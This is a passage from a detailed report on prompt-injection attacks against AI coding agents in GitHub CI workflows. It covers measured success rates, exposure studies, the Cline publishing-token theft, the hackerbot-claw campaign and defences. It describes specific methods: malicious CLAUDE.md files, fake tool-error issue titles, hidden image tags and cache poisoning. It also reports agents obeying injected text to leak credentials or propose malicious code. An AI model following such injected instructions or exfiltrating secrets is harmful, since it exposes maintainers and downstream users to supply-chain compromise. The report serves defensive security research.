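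An attack on the repair job needs no further step, because the job's token can push commits to any branch that the project hasn't protected. If the main branch requires a review, the attacker may still be able to move a version label to code on another branch, because GitHub protects branches and labels with separate rules. The token cannot change workflow files, and it stops working when the job ends, but by then users may already have downloaded a malicious release.

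If the Claude GitHub App is installed, the review job can be the most dangerous of the three, even though repository permissions alone would make it look the safest and the repair job the most dangerous. The app's token can change workflow files as well as code, so an attacker could use it to add a workflow that sends out other secrets stored in the repository, including ones that none of the three agents held.

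## How often do the attacks succeed against current models?

Measured success rates range from well under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending largely on where the attacker puts the instructions and how much work goes into them. Leading models now refuse most instructions in an issue or a pull request's description. But in live CI jobs, seven of nine models obeyed instructions in a configuration file. Newer models have since overtaken those nine, and the main published tests of these newer models did not use a CI job.

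### Eleven attacks on live workflows

The most detailed results from CI jobs come from GitInject, a framework that Isbarov and colleagues built to run attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds a workflow with its source code and secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then runs the job as it would for any project. To detect theft, an ordinary program searches GitHub for the stolen credential, so a hijacked agent can't influence the verdict. For attacks meant to get bad code past a reviewer, a language model judged the review, and the researchers checked each verdict.

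The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 pairs of attack and workflow, running each pair five times per model. The attack worked in 15 of the 23 pairs, including 5 of the 10 that aimed to steal a credential, 5 of the 6 that aimed to mislead a reviewer, and 1 of the 3 that looked for private information.

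The other four successes came from an attack that uses a very long pull request description to keep the agent working at the owner's expense, without stealing anything. It succeeded in all four workflows where the researchers tried it, even with models that refused every other attack. One such pull request cost the owner $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the model refused.

The 15 out of 23 figure counts a pair as a success if the attack worked on even one model, so it is not the chance that an attack will succeed. For example, the theft of Codex's GITHUB_TOKEN through a pull request description worked on the older GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 refused every time. When each model is counted separately, instructions to steal a credential worked in 1 of 16 combinations of model and workflow if they were in a pull request or issue, and in 7 of 9 if they were in a configuration file.

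The table gives the results for each model across thefts and other attacks. It leaves out the cost attack and the tests of Cline.

| Model | Attacks that worked from a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
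| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in a pull request or issue, but four of those six followed a malicious instruction in a configuration file, which the harness presents as the operator's guidance. Seven models in all followed such an instruction, and moving it to the pull request's description stopped the attack in 10 of 14 comparisons with those models.

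Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, resisted attack files that had worked on their predecessors. Both files worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, so a maintainer can't assume that upgrading the model will solve the problem. The researchers decline to call the improvement at Anthropic and OpenAI a trend, since they tried only two such attacks per model and could not tell whether training, capability or the system prompt caused it.

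The pull request results for Claude and Codex show what each agent does with hostile text, but they are weaker evidence that a stranger could have got that text to the agents.

### Rewording the attack and changing the platform

On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs with a given model or failed in all five. Language models are rarely so consistent, so the researchers tested whether the results depended on the attacks' exact wording. For both CLAUDE.md and the pull request's description, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten new versions of each of two attacks, and they ran every version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions in CLAUDE.md succeeded, and all 20 in the description failed.

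Rephrasing the request made no difference against that model, though changing its location did. But each new version kept the original goal, and a real attacker can change the goal or the story around it, so these twenty failures are limited evidence about other kinds of request. Pillar Security's attack on Google's agents, for example, worked because it asked for a process's settings and never mentioned secrets.

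When the researchers tried the two attacks on other platforms, success on GitLab again depended on where the attack was placed, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked from either location. The attempt to mislead the Hugging Face reviewer through the pull request's description succeeded in one of five runs, the only test in which repeated runs gave different results. The researchers wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, so the results do not cover GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo.

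### Why simulators misjudge these attacks

Setting up a live repository takes a minute or two per run, and many researchers instead use simulators, which make up the result of each command. In the comparison by Isbarov and colleagues, AgentDojo missed 71.4 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded on GitHub, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

AgentDojo's simulated machines hold no saved credentials, so a theft appears to fail even if the model did what the attacker asked. Conversely, 14.5 per cent of the cases that had failed on GitHub appeared to succeed in AgentDojo.

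InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. This matched the results on GitHub in 55 of 69 cases (79.7 per cent), compared with 73.9 per cent for AgentDojo. Overall accuracy hides the fact that InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 attacks that succeeded.

The miss rates depend on which attacks the researchers chose. Six of the ten tasks in the comparison needed something found only on a real runner, which put the simulators at a disadvantage. Only 14 cases had succeeded on GitHub, so AgentDojo's true miss rate on cases like these could be from about 45 to 88 per cent.

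A simulator can measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the agent would then reach a credential or whether the credential could leave the job.

### What a small success rate means for an attacker

Five runs are too few to rule out a dangerous attack. An attack that fails in all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4 per cent, according to the 95 per cent confidence interval that Isbarov and colleagues use. An attack with that rate would fail five times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent by the same method would take about 380 runs without a single success. An attack that succeeded in all five runs could have a true rate as low as 56.6 per cent.

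Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

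An attacker can make most of the attempts in private, without opening the hundred hostile pull requests that a maintainer would probably notice. GitInject can speed up attack development by reconstructing an agent's prompt from the workflow file and sending it straight to the model, which takes less than five seconds per attempt. An attacker could do this with any public workflow and open a pull request only once an attack worked.

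Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. Strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula comes close for ten attempts, predicting 38 per cent, but its prediction of 99 per cent for a hundred is far too high. Presumably some test scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so the remaining attempts achieved little after the early successes.

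Thousands of projects use the same few agents, often with a workflow copied from the vendor's example. Finding an attack that works reliably on one project takes luck, but the same attack will probably work on others with the same model and settings.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A public competition on Gray Swan's platform tested some of the same models as GitInject, with far more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.51 per cent for coding agents, compared with 3.13 per cent for agents that operated a graphical interface and 4.82 per cent for agents that used other tools.

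None of these attempts ran in a CI job, but some of the coding scenarios imitated one, with copies of real repositories and GitHub-style pull request reviews. In those scenarios, the attacker's text could be in a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. Participants tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as adding a back door to the code.

To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its answer met the judges' standards, including concealment, in only about half of those. Someone stealing a credential from a CI job may not need concealment, because the job runs unattended and the attacker can have the credential before anyone reads the answer. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant to that kind of attack.

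In other ways, the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attempt, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The competition may be closer to real attacks in CI than elsewhere, because anyone can read a public project's workflow file and often the agent's prompt. Most of the models also had their step-by-step reasoning turned off. When the organisers later replayed successful attacks, one model, Kimi K2, resisted slightly better with reasoning turned on.

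The average success rates reflect how hard it was to find a working attack more than how reliably the attack worked once found. Participants succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, but they broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the organisers replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Attacks that beat strong models often worked on other models too. The 44 attacks in the replay that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with small changes. An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses would do best to prepare the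 attack against the most resistant one.

### What the newer system cards report

AI companies publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with many new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan made from attacks in its competitions. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on many models.

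Fable 5.1 followed the attacker's instructions in 0.1 per cent of single attempts, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2 per cent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Coding was one of Fable 5.1's strongest areas, with a 15-attempt rate of 0.3 per cent.

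About half of the coding results for Fable 5.1 came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests are triggered. This did not noticeably affect the overall result. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered, and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

The benchmark's larger weakness as a guide to real attacks is that nobody designed its attacks to beat Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, since attacks tailored to one model would make the comparison unfair to it. An attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 directly might do much better. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

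Anthropic uses Shade, a program from Gray Swan that learns from a model's responses and improves its attacks. For Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41 per cent for these attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. Resistance has not improved with every release. Anthropic places the coding score of Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, between those of Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reported that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test, although the tests may have changed since. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, so good results in coding may not carry over to an agent that also uses a browser.

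Claude Opus 5.5 followed later in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

All of these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. They also do not cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4.

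The benchmark's attacks arrive in material that the agent reads during its task, such as a file or a web page. In the most successful GitInject attacks, the harness loaded the attacker's file before the task, as instructions from the operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused every theft and every attempt to mislead its review when the instructions came from a pull request or issue, but it followed the instructions in both configuration files. A low attack success rate on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a malicious CLAUDE.md.

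### Attacks on Claude Code and Codex outside CI

Researchers have continued to find attacks that work on models with low attack success rates in benchmarks. For example, the AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" attack worked on Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and on Codex with GPT-5.5, though not in a CI job.

In July 2026, a pseudonymous researcher attacked Claude Code running Fable 5 in a similar setting. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes how the user asked only for a summary of a repository with a short README. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running one's own code on someone else's machine.) The README led the agent through a series of small problems whose solution involved downloading and running an untrusted program. In two of ten runs, the agent inspected the program carefully and refused to run it. The attack triggered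 Anthropic's safety filters in four. The researcher judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had run the program more reliably.

A week later, *[UPDATE] The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol* (2026) reported that a modified version of the attack also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This version replaces the user's goal with a related one. The user asks only for a description, but the agent starts trying to solve the puzzle in the repository. Each step looks like progress on the task, so the agent never sees an obvious demand to do something harmful.

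In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a success rate of 60 to 80 per cent against Claude Code with Opus 5. Claude Code was in Auto Mode, in which a classifier blocks commands that look dangerous and lets the rest run without asking the user. This test did not involve a CI job either. According to Willison (2026), the classifier allowed Claude to start a malicious program. Claude then detected a problem and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked the command.

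Opus 5 followed attackers' instructions in only 0.4 per cent of single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. This is compatible with Rehberger's result because the benchmark averages over many attacks that competitors wrote for other models, whereas Rehberger measured one attack that he developed for this product. His attack was also of a different type. A reader pointed out to Willison that Claude never mistakenly followed malicious instructions from the website involved, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection.

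A test that counts only the instructions a model obeys could therefore miss an attack like Rehberger's. In a CI job, the malicious program in such an attack could still read any credential it has access to.

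## How many projects are exposed, and what thefts have happened?

Wang and colleagues identified 496 public workflows in which they judged that a stranger's text could misdirect a language model or a script that acts on the model's answers. Most of these workflows contain no agent, and the researchers did not count how many could leak a credential. The clearest case of theft through an agent in CI occurred in early 2026, when Cline's publishing token was stolen. Attackers have stolen CI secrets on a much larger scale without an agent, by getting jobs to run their code or by using accounts they had already taken over.

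### Tracing strangers' text through workflow files

The researchers wrote TaintAWI, a program that finds exposed workflows by reading workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, a common way to find security flaws by marking data from an untrusted source and tracing everywhere it could go.

TaintAWI marks text from fields that a stranger can fill in, such as an issue's title, a comment or a branch name. It maps how each workflow passes data between steps and jobs, then follows the marked text through them. If the text reaches the prompt of an action whose model can use tools, TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-agent path. It also marks the model's answer whenever the text reaches a model's prompt. If that answer reaches a command that can do something such as edit an issue or push code, TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-script path.

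The program then discards paths that a stranger can't start. It counts two things as guards: a condition that only maintainers can meet, and a list of permitted callers that doesn't admit everyone. A warning in the prompt to ignore malicious instructions does not count, because the model receives the warning and the attacker's text together.

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found risky paths in 881 workflows and discarded 362 of them because they had a guard. In 306 of those, the only guard was a caller check built into the action. In the other 56, the workflow's author had added a condition.

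The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 workflows by hand, judged 496 exploitable and dismissed 23 as false alarms. Other people had already reported 153 of the exploitable workflows, which were still unfixed. The other 343 were previously unknown.

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions in the study have a caller check. Of the ten most widely used actions, only Claude Code Action and Codex Action have one, but they account for about 73 per cent of the ten actions' combined uses.

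### What the 496 cases include

Only 103 of the 496 workflows pass a stranger's text to an agent with tools. The other 393 use GitHub's AI Inference, which normally just returns text, and the danger comes from a script that acts on the model's answer. The table compares each action's number of exploitable workflows with its total use in the sample.

| Action | Workflows that use it | Judged exploitable | Share |
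|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two actions with a caller check have the lowest rates, which suggests that the check protects many projects whose maintainers never added one. But Claude Code Action's rate may be low for another reason. According to Microsoft, this action can fetch the issue or pull request and build the prompt itself. The stranger's text then doesn't pass through the workflow file, so TaintAWI would not detect it. Such text can still be dangerous, since Aikido's researchers found that attacks worked even when Claude fetched the text with its own tools.

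TaintAWI also doesn't check for hostile configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, and the sample leaves out workflows that start an agent with an ordinary command rather than one of the listed actions. The count of 103 may therefore leave out many workflows in which a stranger's text can reach an agent.

The researchers reviewed the cases but did not test them by attacking live projects. In a real attack, the model might have refused the attacker's instructions, or the job might have held nothing worth stealing. The researchers also sorted the cases by what an attacker could affect, but credential theft was not one of the categories. In 391 workflows, the attacker could change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment, and in 307 the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool.

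An exploitable workflow can contain little to steal, as one widely copied GitHub template shows. The template summarised each new issue with AI Inference and posted the summary as a comment. An early version pasted the model's answer straight into a shell command. If an attacker's issue led the model to write a quotation mark in the right place, the shell could run the rest of the answer as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI flagged still used the old version.

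The template's job holds a GITHUB_TOKEN that can read the code and write to issues, but no provider key or publishing token. An attacker could misuse the GITHUB_TOKEN only until the job ended. At the time of the study, an attacker might also have been able to use the job for cache poisoning, but GitHub's June change now blocks that by default.

Many of the exposed projects may be inactive. Of the 343 new cases, 156 were apparently in repositories with no stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and no record of a successful workflow run. The researchers gave the other 187 priority for disclosure. Of these, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting a flaw. The researchers formally reported the remaining 85, and by the time they wrote the paper, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. The projects that responded ranged from OpenAI's Codex, with about 75,000 stars, to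 a repository with none.

The 496 cases make up 3.7 per cent of the sample, but the share of projects that could lose a credential may be higher or lower, because the count includes workflows with little to steal and misses several routes to an agent. The sample may also miss many workflows with agents. *When an AI agent came knocking* reports more than 10,000 public workflows that used Claude Code Action, about twice as many as in this sample.

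### The theft of Cline's publishing token

Most known attacks on agents in CI are demonstrations by researchers, including Pillar Security's attack on a live Google repository. In Cline's case, however, someone stole a publishing token and used it.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added its issue-sorting workflow on 21 December 2025. Anyone could start Claude by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The job's token allowed it to read the code and write to issues, but not to push code.

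adnanthekhan discovered that an issue's title could take control of this agent. In a copy of Cline's repository, he wrote a title that looked like a tool error and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package could come from an attacker's fork, and installing it ran a script that Claude had no opportunity to inspect. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every test. adnanthekhan reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and made three more attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks, but Cline did not act.

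The test copy was public, and someone else apparently found it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what happened next from an archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account called glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue on the original repository whose title closely followed adnanthekhan's tests. The account closed the issue within about five minutes and changed the title to "user error".

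An attacker who could run commands in the issue-sorting job could also write to the repository's shared cache. They could not overwrite existing files, but they could add more than 10 GB of junk to make GitHub delete them. They could then put hostile files in their place. Cline's nightly release job restored files from that cache and held publishing tokens for npm and two editor extension stores. The tokens were meant for nightly test versions but could also publish ordinary releases.

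Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed several times in an unusual way. adnanthekhan recognised the failures as a sign of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published.

adnanthekhan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that Cline's staff used to check their work listed no active tokens, because it did not show the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous person emailed adnanthekhan to say they had Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension stores, and that these still worked. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

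At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system at the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Users could still install it for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and revoked the correct token.

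Someone must have had the token to publish the unauthorised release, but the evidence that they got it through Claude is circumstantial. Cline explains how an attacker could have used the workflow but presents no record that one did. adnanthekhan considers the workflow the most obvious route but says the actual route is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the workflow.

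Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence. But a draft report in the *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of his investigation leaves open whether someone else obtained the stolen tokens and published the release. A theft through Claude still seems the most likely explanation, because the issue, the cache failures and the release follow the route adnanthekhan had described, in the right order.

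The attacker's motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the same account had just targeted a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for weaknesses. A criminal with the same token could have put malware in the release. The attacker did not need an agent that could change Cline's code, because they could reach the release job through the cache.

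### What hackerbot-claw stole

Shortly after the Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Openwall (2026) published an advisory on 1 March warning that the campaign was exploiting insecure workflows and had compromised several well-known projects.

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes attacks on seven repositories between 21 February and 2 March. Sharma reports in one passage that the attacker's code ran in at least four of them, and in another that it ran in at least six. For some targets, the evidence is indirect, such as a step that took more than two minutes when it should have finished almost instantly.

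In two of the repositories, the account stole a credential. One was awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, where a privileged workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests to check their quality. The attacker opened six pull requests over 18 hours, and their code ran in the last two. The last sent the attacker's server a GITHUB_TOKEN that had write access. Sharma describes what the attacker could have done with the token but does not report that they used it.

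The theft from the security scanner Trivy did much more damage. The attacker's pull request made a privileged workflow run hostile code, which stole a personal access token. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to push a commit directly to the repository. They also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension. According to Pillar Security, the attacker used a prompt to make developers' AI assistants carry out the attack. Those assistants ran on developers' machines, not in Trivy's CI jobs.

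In both cases, the workflows ran the stranger's code themselves, so neither theft depended on deceiving an agent in CI. hackerbot-claw did try to deceive two such agents, but both refused.

The first was an AI code reviewer at the ambient-code project. Its workflow let any user start Claude Code, had write access to the repository and loaded files from outsiders' forks. The attacker replaced CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the attack and warned the maintainers. It also refused to follow a subtler version that presented the instructions as the project's review policy.

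The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed both malicious CLAUDE.md files in tests by Isbarov and colleagues. Sonnet 4.6's refusals are encouraging, but hackerbot-claw asked for conspicuous changes and did not try to extract a credential. The ambient-code workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so the attack might have failed even if Claude had complied.

The second agent sorted issues for the monitoring company Datadog. hackerbot-claw opened two issues with instructions for Claude to label every open issue and to change the file that assigns reviewers. Claude identified both as attacks and continued sorting. Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog write that even a successful attack would not have reached sensitive secrets.

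In another Datadog repository, hackerbot-claw succeeded without relying on a model. The attacker put a command in a file name, and an ordinary script ran it. The attacker then pushed a branch with a harmless commit, but Datadog's repository rules protected the main branch and release labels. Datadog found that the attack exposed no secrets.

### Attempts that Microsoft observed

Microsoft's researchers also found two attempted prompt injections in public repositories whose workflows used agents from several vendors. One was the issue with instructions hidden in an HTML comment. The other, in a fork of a large documentation project, got an agent to propose a malicious change.

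The fork used an agent to resolve new issues. The agent could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. The attacker wrote an issue that appeared to request a diagnostic feature but gave the agent a sequence of steps to follow. The agent found the right page, added an invisible image tag containing hostile code and opened a pull request with the change.

If someone had merged that pull request and published the page, the code would have sent visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in, to the attacker. The attack did not target credentials in the CI job. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test instructions, so the attack may not have succeeded against an unsuspecting project. Still, someone outside Microsoft had got such an agent to act on a stranger's issue.

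### Thefts that needed no agent

Attackers also steal CI secrets in other ways, and some campaigns have reached thousands of repositories. The table lists five campaigns. The figures come from GitGuardian for GhostAction, VPN Central's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates* for prt-scan, The Hacker News for Megalodon, *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), and *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) for wfx-loot. They measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns by harm.

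| Campaign | Method | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, September 2025 | Hostile workflows pushed from compromised accounts | 3,325 stolen secrets |
| prt-scan, April 2026 | Pull requests from outsiders that exploited unsafe workflows | More than 500 pull requests and at least two compromised npm packages |
| Megalodon, May 2026 | Hostile workflows committed under forged names | 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in six hours |
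| Gheist, from September 2026 | Hostile workflows planted with stolen tokens | More than 13,500 branches from over 850 accounts |
| wfx-loot, from November 2026 | A secret-stealing script pushed with stolen tokens | Script ran in more than 1,800 repositories |

Of these, prt-scan is the closest comparison to an attack on an agent, because the attacker was an outsider who had to find a badly configured workflow that would run a stranger's code with access to secrets. Unlike someone attacking an agent, they did not have to persuade a model.

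The wfx-loot attacker already had tokens that could write to the target repositories. Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, according to Zorz. The attacker first used each account to open a harmless-looking pull request to test whether the token could write. Aikido found such tests in 61,764 repositories. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* points out that a test does not show that secrets were stolen, because the attacker pushed the secret-stealing script only where the token and the repository's setup allowed it to run.

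Where the script ran, it collected the workflow's secrets, cloud credentials and tokens for AI services, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also create new access to the victim's cloud accounts that would still work after every stolen secret was replaced. The attacker usually reversed the change and deleted the record of the run within a minute, so a gap in the workflow run numbers was often the only trace.

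An attacker with a write token has little reason to deceive an agent, because they can change the workflow themselves. Deceiving an agent is more useful to someone with no access, whose only other option is to look for a workflow that runs strangers' code or commands. That may be one reason attackers have relied so heavily on stolen tokens and older flaws.

The difference in reported scale does not show how risky an agent is compared with other workflows. Many projects have CI secrets but no agent, and campaigns that reuse branch names or titles are much easier to spot and count than the theft of a single provider key.

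Gheist used stolen tokens to plant workflows that printed a repository's secrets in encoded form, then downloaded the logs and deleted the runs. Since July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. McCarthy and Ramati, of the security company Wiz, found that this had stopped every Gheist run they checked in public repositories. Private repositories did not have this protection, and the attackers succeeded there. Within hours of one such attack, someone was using cloud credentials from the same organisation to look for more secrets.

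Some of Gheist's tokens came from malware on people's computers, and others from earlier attacks on software projects, including the second Trivy attack, in March 2026. That attack followed from hackerbot-claw's theft in February. About four days after the March attack, the same credential-stealing malware appeared in two workflows maintained by Checkmarx, another security company. The Hacker News (2026) quotes an assessment that the attackers had probably used credentials stolen through Trivy.

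## Which defences stop the theft, and what do they cost?

A few workflow changes can stop the known thefts from agents that review pull requests, with little downside. In one experiment, three such changes together blocked every credential theft, and the agents still completed four of five ordinary tasks. But each change blocks a particular method of theft, and attackers have others. Some newer designs instead keep credentials where a hijacked agent can't reach them.

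### Nine attacks and five ordinary tasks

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against nine of their eleven GitInject attacks, the ones that arrive through a pull request. Four of these steal a credential, four mislead the reviewer about a flaw in the code, and one runs up the owner's bill. To measure how much each defence interferes with ordinary reviews, they also gave the agents five harmless review tasks, such as finding a gap in a project's tests or noticing out-of-date documentation. They ran every attack and task five times with each defence.

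| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Credential thefts among them | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not store the checkout token | 6 of 9 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of these changes | 2 of 9 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Refuse outside authors | 0 of 9 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
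| All three changes, and refuse outside authors | 0 of 9 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 | 4 of 5 |

All nine attacks worked without a defence because the researchers used workflow and model combinations already known to be vulnerable. The table therefore shows which attacks a defence blocks, but gives little indication of how often an attack would succeed against a current model.

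The simplest defence is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, that stops the checkout step from saving the GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner. Three of the four thefts failed because the token was not saved there. The fourth still worked because it took Gemini's provider key from a running process, which the checkout step doesn't affect. The setting did not interfere with any of the five tasks, and the researchers recommend it for every project, with or without an agent. A workflow that later pushes commits would need to supply the token in another way.

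Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, since each relied on a shell command. It also blocked the one ordinary task that needed the shell. The attacks that mislead a reviewer still worked, because they don't need tools, only for the agent to leave a flaw out of its review. The billing attack also still worked, because the owner pays for the model's output even if the model can't run anything.

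The researchers warn that blocking these commands does not prevent every way of reaching a credential. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action, for example, the provider key leaked through Claude's file-reading tool, without a shell command. Restricting the agent's tools protects a key only if none of the remaining tools can read it.

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped every attack that relied on CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. Attacks in the pull request's description still worked, including one that stole the GITHUB_TOKEN. This defence also prevents the agent from reviewing genuine changes to documentation. A project could instead run the agent only when source code changes, but an attacker could get around this by including a trivial code change with the malicious CLAUDE.md.

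With all three changes combined, two attacks still worked, the billing attack and one that misled the reviewer through the pull request's description. Neither steals a credential, although a misled reviewer could help malicious code get into the project and reach credentials later. The combination caused no more tasks to fail than restricting tools alone, so the same task probably failed each time. Limiting input size would reduce the billing attack's cost to the victim, but it would also block large genuine contributions.

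Preventing the agent from merging pull requests did not block any of the nine attacks. The agent could still post a stolen token in a comment or write a misleading review that a maintainer could act on.

### Files that a Markdown filter would miss

Agents also load instructions and settings from other kinds of file. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code Action handled `.mcp.json`, a file that lists outside tools for Claude to use. The action took this file from the pull request and automatically started every tool server it listed, so an attacker could run code on the runner as soon as a maintainer or an automatic trigger started Claude on that pull request. Removing Markdown files or using a model that refuses malicious instructions would not have prevented this.

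Anthropic fixed its action so that, before Claude starts, it replaces the contributor's `.mcp.json` and `.claude` folder with the versions from the pull request's target branch, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*. This loses less than deleting the files, because the agent still gets the project's own settings. However, the record does not mention a CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder, where the GitInject attacks put their instructions.

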